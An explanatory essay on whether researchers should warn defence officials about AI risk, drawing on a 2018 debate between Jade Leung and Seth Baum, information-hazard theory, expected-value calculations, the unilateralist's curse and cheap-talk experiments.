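# Does telling defence audiences about AI risk help or harm? The "right ears versus wrong ears" problem

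## The question, and the 2018 debate that posed it

Governments learn about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) partly from outside researchers, think-tank analysts and campaigners who seek out officials and brief them. Some of these people want to brief defence audiences, which here means the armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies, their advisers, and the legislative bodies that oversee them. Others think such briefings could do more harm than good. For example, an advocate might tell an official that AI could take over the world and kill everyone, and the official might hear only that AI could take over the world and ask how his own country can have it first.

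Jade Leung and Seth Baum argued over that example in a workshop at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, transcribed as *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. Leung was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where she studied how large technology firms and the security arms of the US and Chinese governments should deal with one another. Baum came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and had a background in nuclear weapons policy. The motion was that people working on AI strategy should actively engage with the national security and defence parts of the US government. Baum was broadly in favour and Leung was wary.

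An audience member fresh from graduate school in Washington, with friends at think tanks that advise the military, put the difficulty best. This person's impression was that the people in charge were perhaps narrow-minded, but that the large group around them included some thoughtful people. The questioner thought a message could do some good if it reached the right ears there, but that it would be really hard to keep it from the wrong ones, and asked whether that was a danger or whether people would just ignore the message.

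### Listeners and messages

Right ears are listeners who would respond to a warning by reducing the risk, for example by delaying a deployment, funding testing or opening talks with a rival. Wrong ears would respond by raising it, most obviously by entering an AI race, a competition between states or firms to build advanced AI first, with pressure to cut safety. Many listeners will do neither. They should be counted separately, because a briefing that reaches only them wastes time, while one that reaches the wrong ears may help to start a race.

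The content of a message matters as much as its audience. A risk message is a claim that an AI system may fail, behave unpredictably or escape control. A capability message is a claim about how powerful AI is or will be, and what advantage it gives its owner. For example, a general might hear that target-recognition software makes mistakes in snow, which is a risk message, or that it will find targets in half the time, which is a capability message.

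Risk messages also differ in breadth. A narrow message concerns a specific system or use, such as AI in nuclear command. A broad message holds that AI in general will become both decisive and dangerous. It usually rests on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. The fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) addresses a broad message to a defence audience. It argues that the default course of AI development has an unacceptably high likelihood of ending in human extinction, and it calls on the US national security community to help build the capability to halt dangerous AI work. Such a message also carries a capability message, that AI will be powerful, since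 AI too weak to matter in a war would hardly threaten the species.

### Baum's case for talking

Baum thought the take-over-the-world objection came too late, because runaway AI had been in the headlines for years and Leung's own institute had caused some of them. He said anyone worried about officials knowing of the idea could equally ask whether *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the institute's director Nick Bostrom, should have been published. Leung polled the room, and Baum remarked that the vote did not make the answer true. But he conceded that advocates who repeat an idea can strengthen it in a listener's mind, "and that can matter". A weaker form of the objection therefore still holds, because true information can do harm (an "information hazard") by drawing attention to an idea as well as by informing people of it.

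Documents from the time support his claim about awareness. In October 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a report on the future of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, reprinted the relevant passages in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The officials described machines that might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because they expected no AGI for at least decades. President Obama said in the same month that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

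The Pentagon had also heard warnings about AI well before the workshop. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, quoted Stephen Hawking on the end of the human race and Elon Musk on "our biggest existential threat" in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The group wrote that such threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, and advised the department to keep its AGI research modest. The Pentagon's request for the study is more revealing, because the same office expressed both ambition and concern. Its research office wrote that "we must develop the science base" for general machine intelligence. A few paragraphs later, it cited the 2015 open letter in which leading researchers had voiced concern about AI, and asked whether anyone could trust such agents to do what we want.

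The two official studies match what Baum reported from his own conversations, though they are not a survey of officers. He said officials knew about the idea of superintelligence but did not believe it. Some thought it would never come, and others thought it was too far off for busy people with short time horizons to consider. He risked being dismissed if he raised it, so he mostly left it out and instead told them to be careful about AI that acts unpredictably and causes unintended harm. That advice applies to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as well as to more powerful AI, and he found people very receptive to it, especially about nuclear weapons.

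The approach drew on an argument that Baum (2016) had made in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. People who worry about distant superintelligence and people who worry about present-day AI need not choose between the two concerns, Baum argued, because some actions address both. If that is right, a message about present-day AI can also help with superintelligence without mentioning it. If it is wrong, the speaker gains little beyond a friendly hearing. At the workshop, Baum claimed only that listeners who heard the message "might or might not do much with it" and that it would probably not push them in the wrong direction. The message is safe partly because it is vague, since an officer can agree that weapons should not cause unintended harm without agreeing to delay any weapon.

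Part of Baum's case is out of date. In 2018, officials' disbelief made the broad message useless but also fairly harmless, because people don't race to build something they think is impossible. That protection has since weakened. In 10 Downing Street's 2026 release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that, when asked in Parliament that September about the dangers of AI, he agreed that it posed risks to national security and immediately added that it could also help keep the country safer. Baum's claim that the idea is already public is stronger now than when he made it, but his claim that officials dismiss it no longer holds at the top of at least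 one government.

### Leung's case for caution

Leung thought that little useful engagement with defence bodies was possible at that stage and that there was a lot of room to do wrong, though she did not argue for silence. For every case where engagement would be useful, she could see many more where it might be a bad idea. She traced the disagreement to a few underlying assumptions and said there were three axes, but she did not know what the third was.

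One axis is how competent defence bodies are with AI. Some people believe that they are nearly useless at it and could do nothing in-house to make it less safe. Others believe that they could develop AI or gain control of it, and that once they understood what it can do, they would want it and pursue it well. Leung thought them more capable than most people do, and thought it wise to assume so even if she was wrong. Baum's 2017 survey of projects to build AGI is some evidence against her view, since it found that most were in companies and universities and that the few in government tended to be small. But a state does not need its own laboratory if it can buy or commandeer a company's model. In another 2018 talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, Leung argued that companies were better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems. Her Oxford thesis,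 *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, set out a model of how states, firms and researchers deal with one another over strategic technologies.

Leung's other axis is disposition, meaning whether people in national security can absorb a story about long-term risk or will treat any information as a way to secure a strategic advantage. She said she would like to believe that they could accept the risk story, but she knew of no precedent for that and much more precedent for them pursuing advantage.

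On her account, briefing a defence body does harm only if that body both wants the technology and is able to build or obtain it. Someone who favours briefings therefore has to show only that one of these conditions fails. A body that takes the warning to heart is the audience everybody hopes for, and a body that cannot build or obtain the technology does limited damage by wanting it, although an inept agency with a large budget can still pay others to hurry.

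JASON's study is a small piece of evidence for her view on disposition. The scientists who set aside the existential threat also wrote that the importance of AI to the Defense Department, and of AGI if it were to advance, was "so self-evident that it needs little elucidation here". They had heard both claims and accepted only the one about importance, but they did not go on to propose a race. They also took a narrower warning seriously, devoting a chapter to deep learning's weaknesses in areas such as reliability and verifiability, which is close to the message that Baum found easy to deliver.

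Baum answered that people vary on both axes. He said that even one country's national security community contains every level of technical skill and philosophical understanding, many ideologies, and very different degrees of interest in discussing AI risk. He recommended getting to know them, dressing as they do, learning their vocabulary and seeing which conversations go well. Leung agreed that trust takes time to build and that starting early could make sense.

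Baum's own experience showed that familiarity with an audience does not always prevent a speaker from misjudging it. In a separate talk to effective altruists in San Francisco in 2018, he used "mirror imaging", a term from intelligence analysis, for the mistake of assuming that other people think as you do. He had made this mistake himself with a paper on nuclear deterrence that considered a role for biological weapons. Security specialists reacted with great hostility, although some of them had seen drafts and the reviewers at a security journal had let the passage through.

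Leung later served as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, and national security was among the areas she supported, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Her two tests, and a tension

Leung replied to the question about right and wrong ears with two tests for a message. The first is what information it contains and whether that information is good or bad to share. The second is whether the speaker can shape how listeners receive it, or whether they will act on it in ways the speaker can't control.

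She was fairly relaxed about content. She said it is generally good to give people a finer picture of what the technology does and does not do. She thought the same of the risk narrative, because it can lead somewhere good if it reaches the right ears, and the wrong ones are "just going to ignore it anyway". But she doubted that advocates could pick the right ears, even in a community as mixed as the questioner described, or that a message would reliably travel up the hierarchy to a decision maker and lead to useful action.

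Baum found it hard to generalise. For a truly sensitive message, he advised researching the listener and the chain of command, and preferring people you have reason to trust. But he acknowledged that even then "You don't know who else I'm talking to". Neither speaker had a solution to this problem of leakage, in which the intended listener passes the message on to others. Baum added that the outcome could depend on arcane points of bureaucratic procedure.

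Leung's answer is hard to reconcile with what she had said a few minutes earlier, when she described people disposed to turn whatever they hear towards military advantage, "regardless of what you're saying to them". In her answer, she treated such people as ignoring a warning and so doing no harm with it. A warning is not safe if they exploit everything they hear, and much of the reason for caution disappears if they ignore warnings.

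Much of the conflict disappears if one separates messages about risk from messages about capability. When Leung spoke about competence, she feared that defence bodies would act on "an understanding of significant capabilities of AI". She expected belligerent listeners to ignore "information about there being a risk". A person can consistently seek power and disregard danger, and on this reading she was worried about capability messages but not about risk messages.

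It does not remove the conflict entirely. A broad warning that AI could take over the world has to include the claim that AI could be that powerful, and a listener who ignores the danger is still left with that claim. Leung's reassurance therefore applies to Baum's advice to avoid unintended harm, but not to the example with which the two of them began. Narrow warnings also carry some risk, because armed forces attack systems as well as operate them, and an officer who learns how an image classifier fails also learns something about the enemy's classifier.

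### Should anyone publish measurements of progress?

The last question on defence was about a message purely on AI capability. An audience member asked what would happen if measurements of progress in algorithms and hardware, and of the money going into AI, became public and national security bodies noticed.

Leung favoured publishing measures of AI progress. She said that devising them helps researchers decide what they care about measuring, and that systematic figures let people discuss in advance which thresholds should change their strategy. She doubted that anyone could stop publication, and thought it a net benefit even if someone could. She also did not think it necessarily bad for defence bodies to understand progress as well as the technical community does. Baum assumed that if US intelligence wants a straightforward piece of information, it will get it. He cared more about what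 the figures would mean to their readers, and thought effective altruists overrated their own importance in this respect, because to a large bureaucracy they were one voice among many and could often "hide in plain sight".

Leung's reply shows that she was not much troubled by accurate numbers that a defence ministry could collect anyway, though they are capability messages by any definition. Her remaining concern was the interpretation that these numbers add up to a decisive advantage for whoever moves first. Baum also thought people should take care with that interpretation. Advocates of a broad message supply it, and whether this makes any difference depends on how many other people already do.

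Neither speaker presented data. Leung argued from precedent and Baum from his own meetings, and when Leung asked the questioner whether particular groups in Washington tended to be the right ears, the discussion moved on without an answer. Most of their disagreement could still be tested against evidence. Do officials who hear a risk message change what they fund, test or order, and in which direction? Do officers, civil servants and legislators respond differently, and can an outsider predict who will respond in which way? When a warning is passed up a hierarchy, does the minister hear about both the danger and the power of the technology, or only the power? Does advice to avoid unintended harm change any actual weapon? And among officials who come to believe the broad message, as few did in 2018, is the wish to be careful stronger than the wish to be first?

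## When a message is worth sending: a calculation

Leung and Baum disagreed mainly about how defence audiences would respond to a warning. A speaker also needs to know how much good a careful response would do, how much harm an ambitious one would do, and what officials will hear if the speaker says nothing. A short expected-value calculation combines these factors and helps show which disagreements matter, but it can't settle whether to give a particular briefing because nobody has measured most of its terms.

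### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The paper lists such harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. It also leaves out false information, since most of the ways it hurts people are obvious. But a ministry that spends heavily on AI because of a mistaken forecast can do as much damage as one that acts on a correct forecast, so the calculation below covers both true and false information.

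Four of his types matter for defence briefings. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a test report listing the conditions in which a missile-defence system misses. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is enough for someone who can work out the details. For example, a state that learns a rival has built a new kind of weapon knows that such a weapon is possible, even if it knows nothing about the design.

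An attention hazard arises when a speaker draws attention to something people already know. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary must search countless ways of doing harm for the best ones, so a country that talks constantly about defending itself against one kind of attack helps the adversary choose. Similarly, a defence ministry may know of a hundred uses for AI and start to favour one after several visiting experts describe it as the most dangerous.

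A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example was an academic who avoids an important subject because it attracts cranks. An officer who brings up AI takeover at a planning meeting may likewise lose the respect of colleagues, who then learn not to raise it themselves. Baum avoided superintelligence in his briefings partly for this reason.

These distinctions affect which precautions work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Restricting detail guards against data hazards but does little about idea and attention hazards, because the general finding that AI could decide wars is what the wrong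 audience would act on.

### Benefit, harm and the share of right ears

Suppose a speaker briefs a mixed group and every listener reacts in some way. Let g be the share of right ears, B the benefit when a right ear hears the message, and H the harm when a wrong ear hears it, with both in the same units. The average value of the message per listener is gB − (1−g)H. The message is worth sending if this value is positive, which happens when g exceeds H/(B+H). More than half of the listeners must be right ears if harm and benefit are equal, and more than 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit.

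If B is 10, H is 30 and g is 0.7 (invented numbers), the right ears add 7 and the wrong ears subtract 9, so the message has a value of −2. Seventy percent of listeners would respond well, but the break-even share is 75%, so the speaker should not send it.

There are reasons to think H is larger than B. A careful official is often one check among several, while a new weapons programme can provoke rivals and is hard to cancel. Bostrom added that military research leaks, through spies or because rivals watch and copy, so a country may end up facing weapons it invented. He thought a country far ahead might even do better to slow down. If it can't keep secrets for more than about one generation of weapons, working faster doesn't widen its lead and only gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. The harm from reaching a wrong ear therefore includes whatever his country's rivals go on to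 build.

B can be large too, if the message reaches someone who can stop a dangerous system altogether. But B depends on whether there is something useful to do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that whether published research helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible. An official who takes a warning seriously but has no remedy to fund contributes little. Leung pressed Baum on this at the workshop, asking how a better grasp of AI concepts among officials would reduce risk.

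Computer security specialists have faced a similar choice about whether to reveal software flaws. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire in 2004 classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. He concluded that disclosure in a military setting tends to help only the attackers, because the defenders can identify one another and have a hierarchy that puts better defences in place. Openness works better when many outsiders need the information and nobody can reach only the friendly ones. An advocate warning about AI is somewhere in between, since a defence ministry has a hierarchy but an outsider can't easily tell who in it is friendly. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying the software answer to AI research, where nobody can assume that disclosure favours defence.

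Real audiences also include people who do nothing. If w is the share of wrong ears, the value becomes gB − wH, and the message is worth sending if the ratio of right ears to wrong ears exceeds H/B. For example, if half the audience ignores the briefing and the rest split seven to three as before, the value is −1 instead of −2. People who ignore a message make its net effect smaller but don't change whether that effect is good or bad. Leung's reassurance that belligerent listeners would ignore a warning implies that w is close to zero, in which case even a few right ears justify the speaker's time.

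### Choosing listeners and losing control of the message

A speaker who briefs people in private can choose them. If nine in ten of the people chosen are right ears, the same message is worth 9 − 3, or +6.

Choosing listeners works worst in hostile institutions, where it is most needed, because few officials there are right ears. A speaker might classify each official correctly nine times in ten and brief only those who seem to be right ears. If 70% of officials are right ears, about 95% of those briefed will be. If only 10% are, the speaker will brief as many wrong ears as right ones, and the value falls to −10.

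The calculation also has to allow for leakage. Suppose each right ear has a 25% chance of passing the message to a wrong one, who then does the full harm of 30. Each right ear is now worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and the total drops to −0.75.

| Invented case | Calculation | Value per listener |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, 70% right ears | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 | −2 |
| Chosen listeners, 90% right ears | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 | +6 |
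| Chosen listeners, 25% leakage | 0.9 × (10 − 7.5) − 0.1 × 30 | −0.75 |

With these numbers, leakage above about 22% makes a carefully targeted briefing harmful. But the example leaves out that a right ear may also pass the message to another right ear. If that is equally likely, the value rises to +1.5. A warning usually has to pass through several people to reach anyone who can act on it, so a speaker who swears listeners to secrecy prevents some of the benefit along with the harm.

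A message is more likely to leak when more people hear it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, made this point about AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If each of ten listeners has an independent 5% chance of passing a message to a wrong ear, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Thurnherr put risk estimates and capability forecasts in a "gray area", where institutes should decide case by case whether to share them. Such estimates could help governments agree, but an estimate of how someone might misuse a model could also tempt a malicious actor to get hold of it.

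A speaker can change the message as well as the audience. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advised scientists to disclose dangerous findings in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. For a defence briefing, that might mean explaining how to test a system before buying it and leaving out predictions about who will win an AI race. The right listeners get most of the benefit from such a talk, and the wrong ones learn little that would make them hurry. This approach has limits because safety and capability overlap. Thurnherr noted that research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, and armed forces want reliable systems.

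### When officials have already heard it

Baum's main argument for talking was that officials had already heard about runaway AI. In the calculation, prior awareness makes a message less informative, which shrinks its effects. If it shrinks the benefit and the harm equally, the message's net value gets smaller but keeps the same sign. Halving both changes the broadcast's value from −2 to −1, which is still a reason not to speak, and the targeted briefing's from +6 to +3.

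The argument supports speaking only if awareness reduces the harm more than the benefit. If awareness halves the harm and leaves the benefit unchanged, the broadcast is worth 7 − 4.5 = +2.5. This could happen if ambitious officials heard about AI's power years ago and are already acting on it, while cautious ones have heard of the danger but not of anything they could do about it. If awareness instead halves the benefit and leaves the harm unchanged, the value is −5.5. That might happen if cautious officials have already done what they can and ambitious ones are waiting for a respected outsider to confirm that the technology is real.

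A public idea can still pose an attention hazard. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* describes each repetition of a public hazard in biology as contributing to a tragedy of the commons. For that reason, one of its paragraphs has no citations.

The calculation also depends on who already knows the information. Lewis and colleagues argued that people can share easily discovered information when the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it or will soon find it. When there are many unsophisticated misusers, most of them might not make even an easy discovery on their own. By this reasoning, Baum's argument is strongest for a large intelligence agency and weaker for a small country's defence ministry. Lewis and colleagues also report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme, although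 biological weapons were already widely known.

The blog Shostack + Friends (2004) questioned a related assumption in debates about software flaws, that outsiders already know everything relevant. It distinguished public, restricted and underground markets for information. Officials also differ in what they know, and an idea that has been in the newspapers for years may be new to the person who sets a budget. Even officials who have heard an idea may not believe it, so a persuasive speaker could still have changed a great deal among the sceptical officials Baum met.

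### The cost of silence

So far, silence has had a value of zero. But officials who don't hear from a cautious advocate may hear from a contractor with something to sell. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone else gives them a worse version of the message, with a value of −6. Silence then has an expected value of −3, and the broadcast, at −2, is the better choice if it replaces the worse version.

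If the contractor is just as likely to turn up whether or not the advocate speaks, speaking adds −2 to the expected −3, and silence is better. With these numbers, the advocate should speak only if doing so lowers the chance of the worse version by more than about 33 percentage points, for example from 50% to below about 17%. An early briefing might also make officials more sceptical of a later sales pitch, which would count in its favour in the same way. The prospect that someone else will tell officials therefore justifies a briefing only if the advocate expects it to change what officials hear from others or how they respond.

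Silence can also let well-meaning people cause accidents. In 2001, Australian researchers published work on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears about what someone might do with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government thought publication safer largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the information could only endanger society. Similarly, a defence official who has never heard how an AI system fails may buy it in good faith.

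Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new botulinum toxin in 2013, said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it, and withheld its genetic sequence. This severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. A warning about AI that circulates only among trusted officials may likewise not reach the people best placed to find any errors in it.

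Bostrom wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", meaning that people should proceed as though the hazard did not exist. He added that when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to provide more. An official who has heard that AI will be powerful but not that it may be uncontrollable has partial information, so the case for speaking to that official is stronger than for speaking to one who has heard neither claim.

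### Ten advocates with good intentions

However carefully one advocate does this calculation, others may be doing it too, and only one of them has to decide to send the message. Suppose ten advocates are considering the same briefing, that it would do harm, and that each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the briefing is given about 65% of the time, even though each advocate is right nine times in ten.

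Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse. If N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1−p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction can overpay because the highest bid comes from whoever most overestimated the item's value. Whether a secret stays secret depends on the person most optimistic about revealing it.

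Bostrom and colleagues offer the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which on this account set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

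One of their remedies is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is hard to do when sharing the information is dangerous, and advocates may not know who else is considering a briefing. Another remedy is for each person to assume they are the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether the message still looks good. In their worked example, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but in a group of four, each person should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

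They also suggest that people keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act, for example by following existing rules or taking a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. In the example of the ten advocates, a majority would wrongly approve the briefing only about once in 7,000 cases if their errors were independent. If all ten had read the same books and always made the same mistakes, the harmful message would get out 10% of the time with or without a vote.

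One obvious objection is that deference can keep people silent when they should speak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressures to conform are still strong and that a general rule of deference would add to them. It also claims that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in the spread of weapons technology. If that is true of AI, advocates achieve little by holding back, because contractors will brief the ministry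 anyway.

The mathematics supports part of this objection. If any one of ten advocates can veto a joint briefing, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a good message as harmful, the group will drop a good message 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Staying silent whenever anyone objects therefore replaces a bias towards speaking with a bias towards silence, which a majority vote avoids. One reader who commented on the essay advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", because agreement means more when people have reached it independently.

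*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more formal version for research results. A committee would record who could misuse a result, how likely and how serious the misuse would be, and what would make the result safer to share. It would also set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. If someone contested a restriction, a second committee would review it, with at least half of its members new to the case. The review date and the second committee are useful protections against undue silence. But advocates who brief governments would need to agree on who convenes such a committee, and a contractor would have no reason to obey it.

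Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought institutions often manage the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three. Defence briefings have only some of the protection that drugs have. Lawyers and budget officials may stop a bad project that results from a briefing, but no office checks whether the briefing has made a ministry keener to race.

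### What evidence could measure

Researchers could use surveys and experiments to estimate the shares of right ears, wrong ears and people who ignore a message. They would have to ask what officials would fund or order, since a worried official may respond by racing. They would also have to account for power, because one minister who wants to race can outweigh ten careful analysts. Speakers could measure their own skill at choosing listeners by writing down a prediction before each meeting and checking it later. Researchers could study leakage by comparing a briefing with the memos that followed it, or by passing a message along a chain of people and recording what the last person hears. They can use documents and interviews to find out what officials had already heard and whether they believed it.

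Benefit and harm are much harder to estimate, because they depend on what happens after a decision, and nobody can rerun an AI race without the briefing. Advocates therefore seldom learn whether a message they judged good was harmful, so their error rate in the unilateralist's curse is also hard to measure. The history of earlier weapons provides a few cases to study, and exercises provide simulated ones.

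But a speaker may not need exact figures for benefit and harm. Suppose a study found six right ears for every wrong ear. Leaving leakage aside, the message would then be worth sending unless a wrong ear did more than six times as much harm as a right ear did good. Someone who put that ratio at two and someone who put it at four could agree to go ahead. If the study found only three right ears for every wrong one, they would disagree.

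## What models of communication and of races predict

The expected-value rule assumes that listeners believe what they hear. But officials know that an adviser wants something from them, and an adviser who fears one office's reaction has a reason to slant what every office hears. Economists study this problem with models of "cheap talk", meaning claims that people can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. Other researchers have modelled races to build a dangerous technology and asked how the racers behave as they learn more about one another. Both kinds of model help show what has to be true for a warning to work, though neither measures what real officials do.

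### One adviser and two offices

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a sender who knows which of two possibilities is true and two receivers who don't. Each receiver chooses between two actions, wants the one that fits the truth, and is unaffected by what the other receiver does. The sender cares about both choices but can influence them only by talking.

Suppose an adviser has tested a new AI system and knows whether it is dangerous (powerful and hard to control) or ordinary. A safety-minded office will delay the system if it thinks it is dangerous. A competition-minded office will start a crash programme to build more like it. Score the adviser's gain when an office believes the truth, with zero for when it believes the opposite. With the safety office, the truth is worth 2 to him in either case. With the competition office, it is worth −3 if the system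 is dangerous, because of the crash programme, and 1 if it is ordinary, because the office saves its money. (All these scores are invented.)

In private, an office can trust the adviser if he gains when it believes the truth, whether the system is dangerous or ordinary. This is true of the safety office but not of the competition office, to which he would call a dangerous system ordinary to avoid losing 3. If the competition office understands his motives, it will learn nothing from him and will act on what it already believed.

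When the adviser speaks to both offices at once, he adds the scores, and honest talk is possible only if neither total is negative. The total for an ordinary system is 3, but for a dangerous one it is 2 − 3 = −1. He would therefore call a dangerous system ordinary in public, so even the safety office could no longer trust him. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. One of their examples is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

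Now suppose the competition office would react less strongly, so that the −3 becomes −1. The total for a dangerous system is then 2 − 1 = 1, and the adviser can be honest in public. The competition office learns the truth too, even though it could not have trusted him in private. This is one-sided discipline, in which the presence of one audience keeps the speaker honest with the other.

Sometimes a speaker can be honest with two audiences together but not with either one alone, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. For example, a contractor might want a ministry's buyers to think his system is powerful and its safety inspectors to think it is limited. Suppose that if the system is powerful, he gains 3 when the buyers learn the truth and loses 1 when the inspectors do. If it is limited, he loses 1 when the buyers learn the truth and gains 3 when the inspectors do. Neither group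 can trust him in private, but he gains 2 overall from telling both the truth in either case, so he can be honest in a joint meeting. A ministry therefore has a reason to have its buyers and inspectors meet a contractor together.

### Telling the two offices different stories

The model gives an adviser facing the −3 little reason to tell the safety office that the system is dangerous and the competition office that it is ordinary. A competition office that understands his motives will ignore the reassurance, so he gains nothing from it. If the office is naive, the lie works until the two offices talk to each other. Farrell and Gibbons left reputation out of their model, but a real adviser caught in such a lie would probably lose the safety office's trust as well.

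These models predict that a speaker in this position will tell the truth privately to the audience that can trust him and tell the other nothing informative. That depends on the safety office keeping quiet. If there is a chance q that it passes on what he said, his gain from honesty about a dangerous system is 2 − 3q, which is positive when q is below two-thirds. Above that, he has a reason to mislead even the office he trusts. The prospect of a leak can therefore do damage even if nothing leaks, because a speaker who expects one may weaken the warning and a listener who knows this may discount it.

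Sometimes the adviser does best by saying nothing to either office. Suppose the safety office delays anything it knows nothing about, and the competition office refuses to fund anything unproven. If the system is dangerous, silence is worth 2 to him and honest public talk only 1, even with the milder score of −1. If the system is ordinary, silence is worth 1 and honest public talk 3. An adviser who must choose a policy before running the test should choose silence only if he thinks the chance of danger is above two-thirds. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about a boss who wants both candidates for a promotion to stay, and so doesn't reveal which will get it.

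### What students did in a laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who reported heads or tails and could lie. The receivers saw the report and then chose their actions. Students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, in which the sender had to give both receivers the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the pair games, so the experiment showed how adding a second receiver changed play. Students switched partners and roles at random between rounds and earned between $24.80 and $33.20, including $10 for turning up.

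| Case | True messages to each receiver alone | True messages to both together | Prediction for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |

Messages that are true 50% of the time are worthless, since random reports would be true as often. Senders became much more honest when two opposite temptations cancelled out, and somewhat less honest when a receiver with opposed interests joined one with shared interests. In all ten such comparisons that Battaglini and Makarov made between pair games and three-person games, senders' behaviour changed as the theory predicts. But senders lied less than the theory predicts. In the subversion game, where public messages should have been worthless, four in five were true.

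Receivers matched the theory in eight of the ten comparisons, but one of their mistakes was large. In the one-sided discipline game, receivers whose interests clashed with the sender's should have believed every message, because the other receiver's presence kept the sender honest. They acted as if the message were true only 17% of the time, although 92% of messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that they considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. In the subversion game, receivers who shared the sender's interests believed the message only 22% of the time, and would have done much better by trusting it.

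If officials behave like these students, both offices could fail to take an honest public warning at face value. The competition office might dismiss it because the adviser is on the other side, and the safety office might suspect that he had softened it for the competition office. But officials have to guess what an adviser wants, whereas the students could see everyone's payoffs on a screen. The students also made fewer mistakes with practice, especially in the games they found hardest, which suggests that an adviser who meets officials regularly may do better than one who visits once.

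Other experiments make the effect look less dependable. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues' *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (2013) found that speaking in public disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. In Li and Peeters's *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, the receivers played firms deciding whether to enter the same market, so each firm's choice affected the other. Senders had a reason to understate demand, but they revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts.

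### A race in which caution costs speed

Leung favoured publishing measures of AI progress, and Baum thought US intelligence would get such information anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to worry about publication. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

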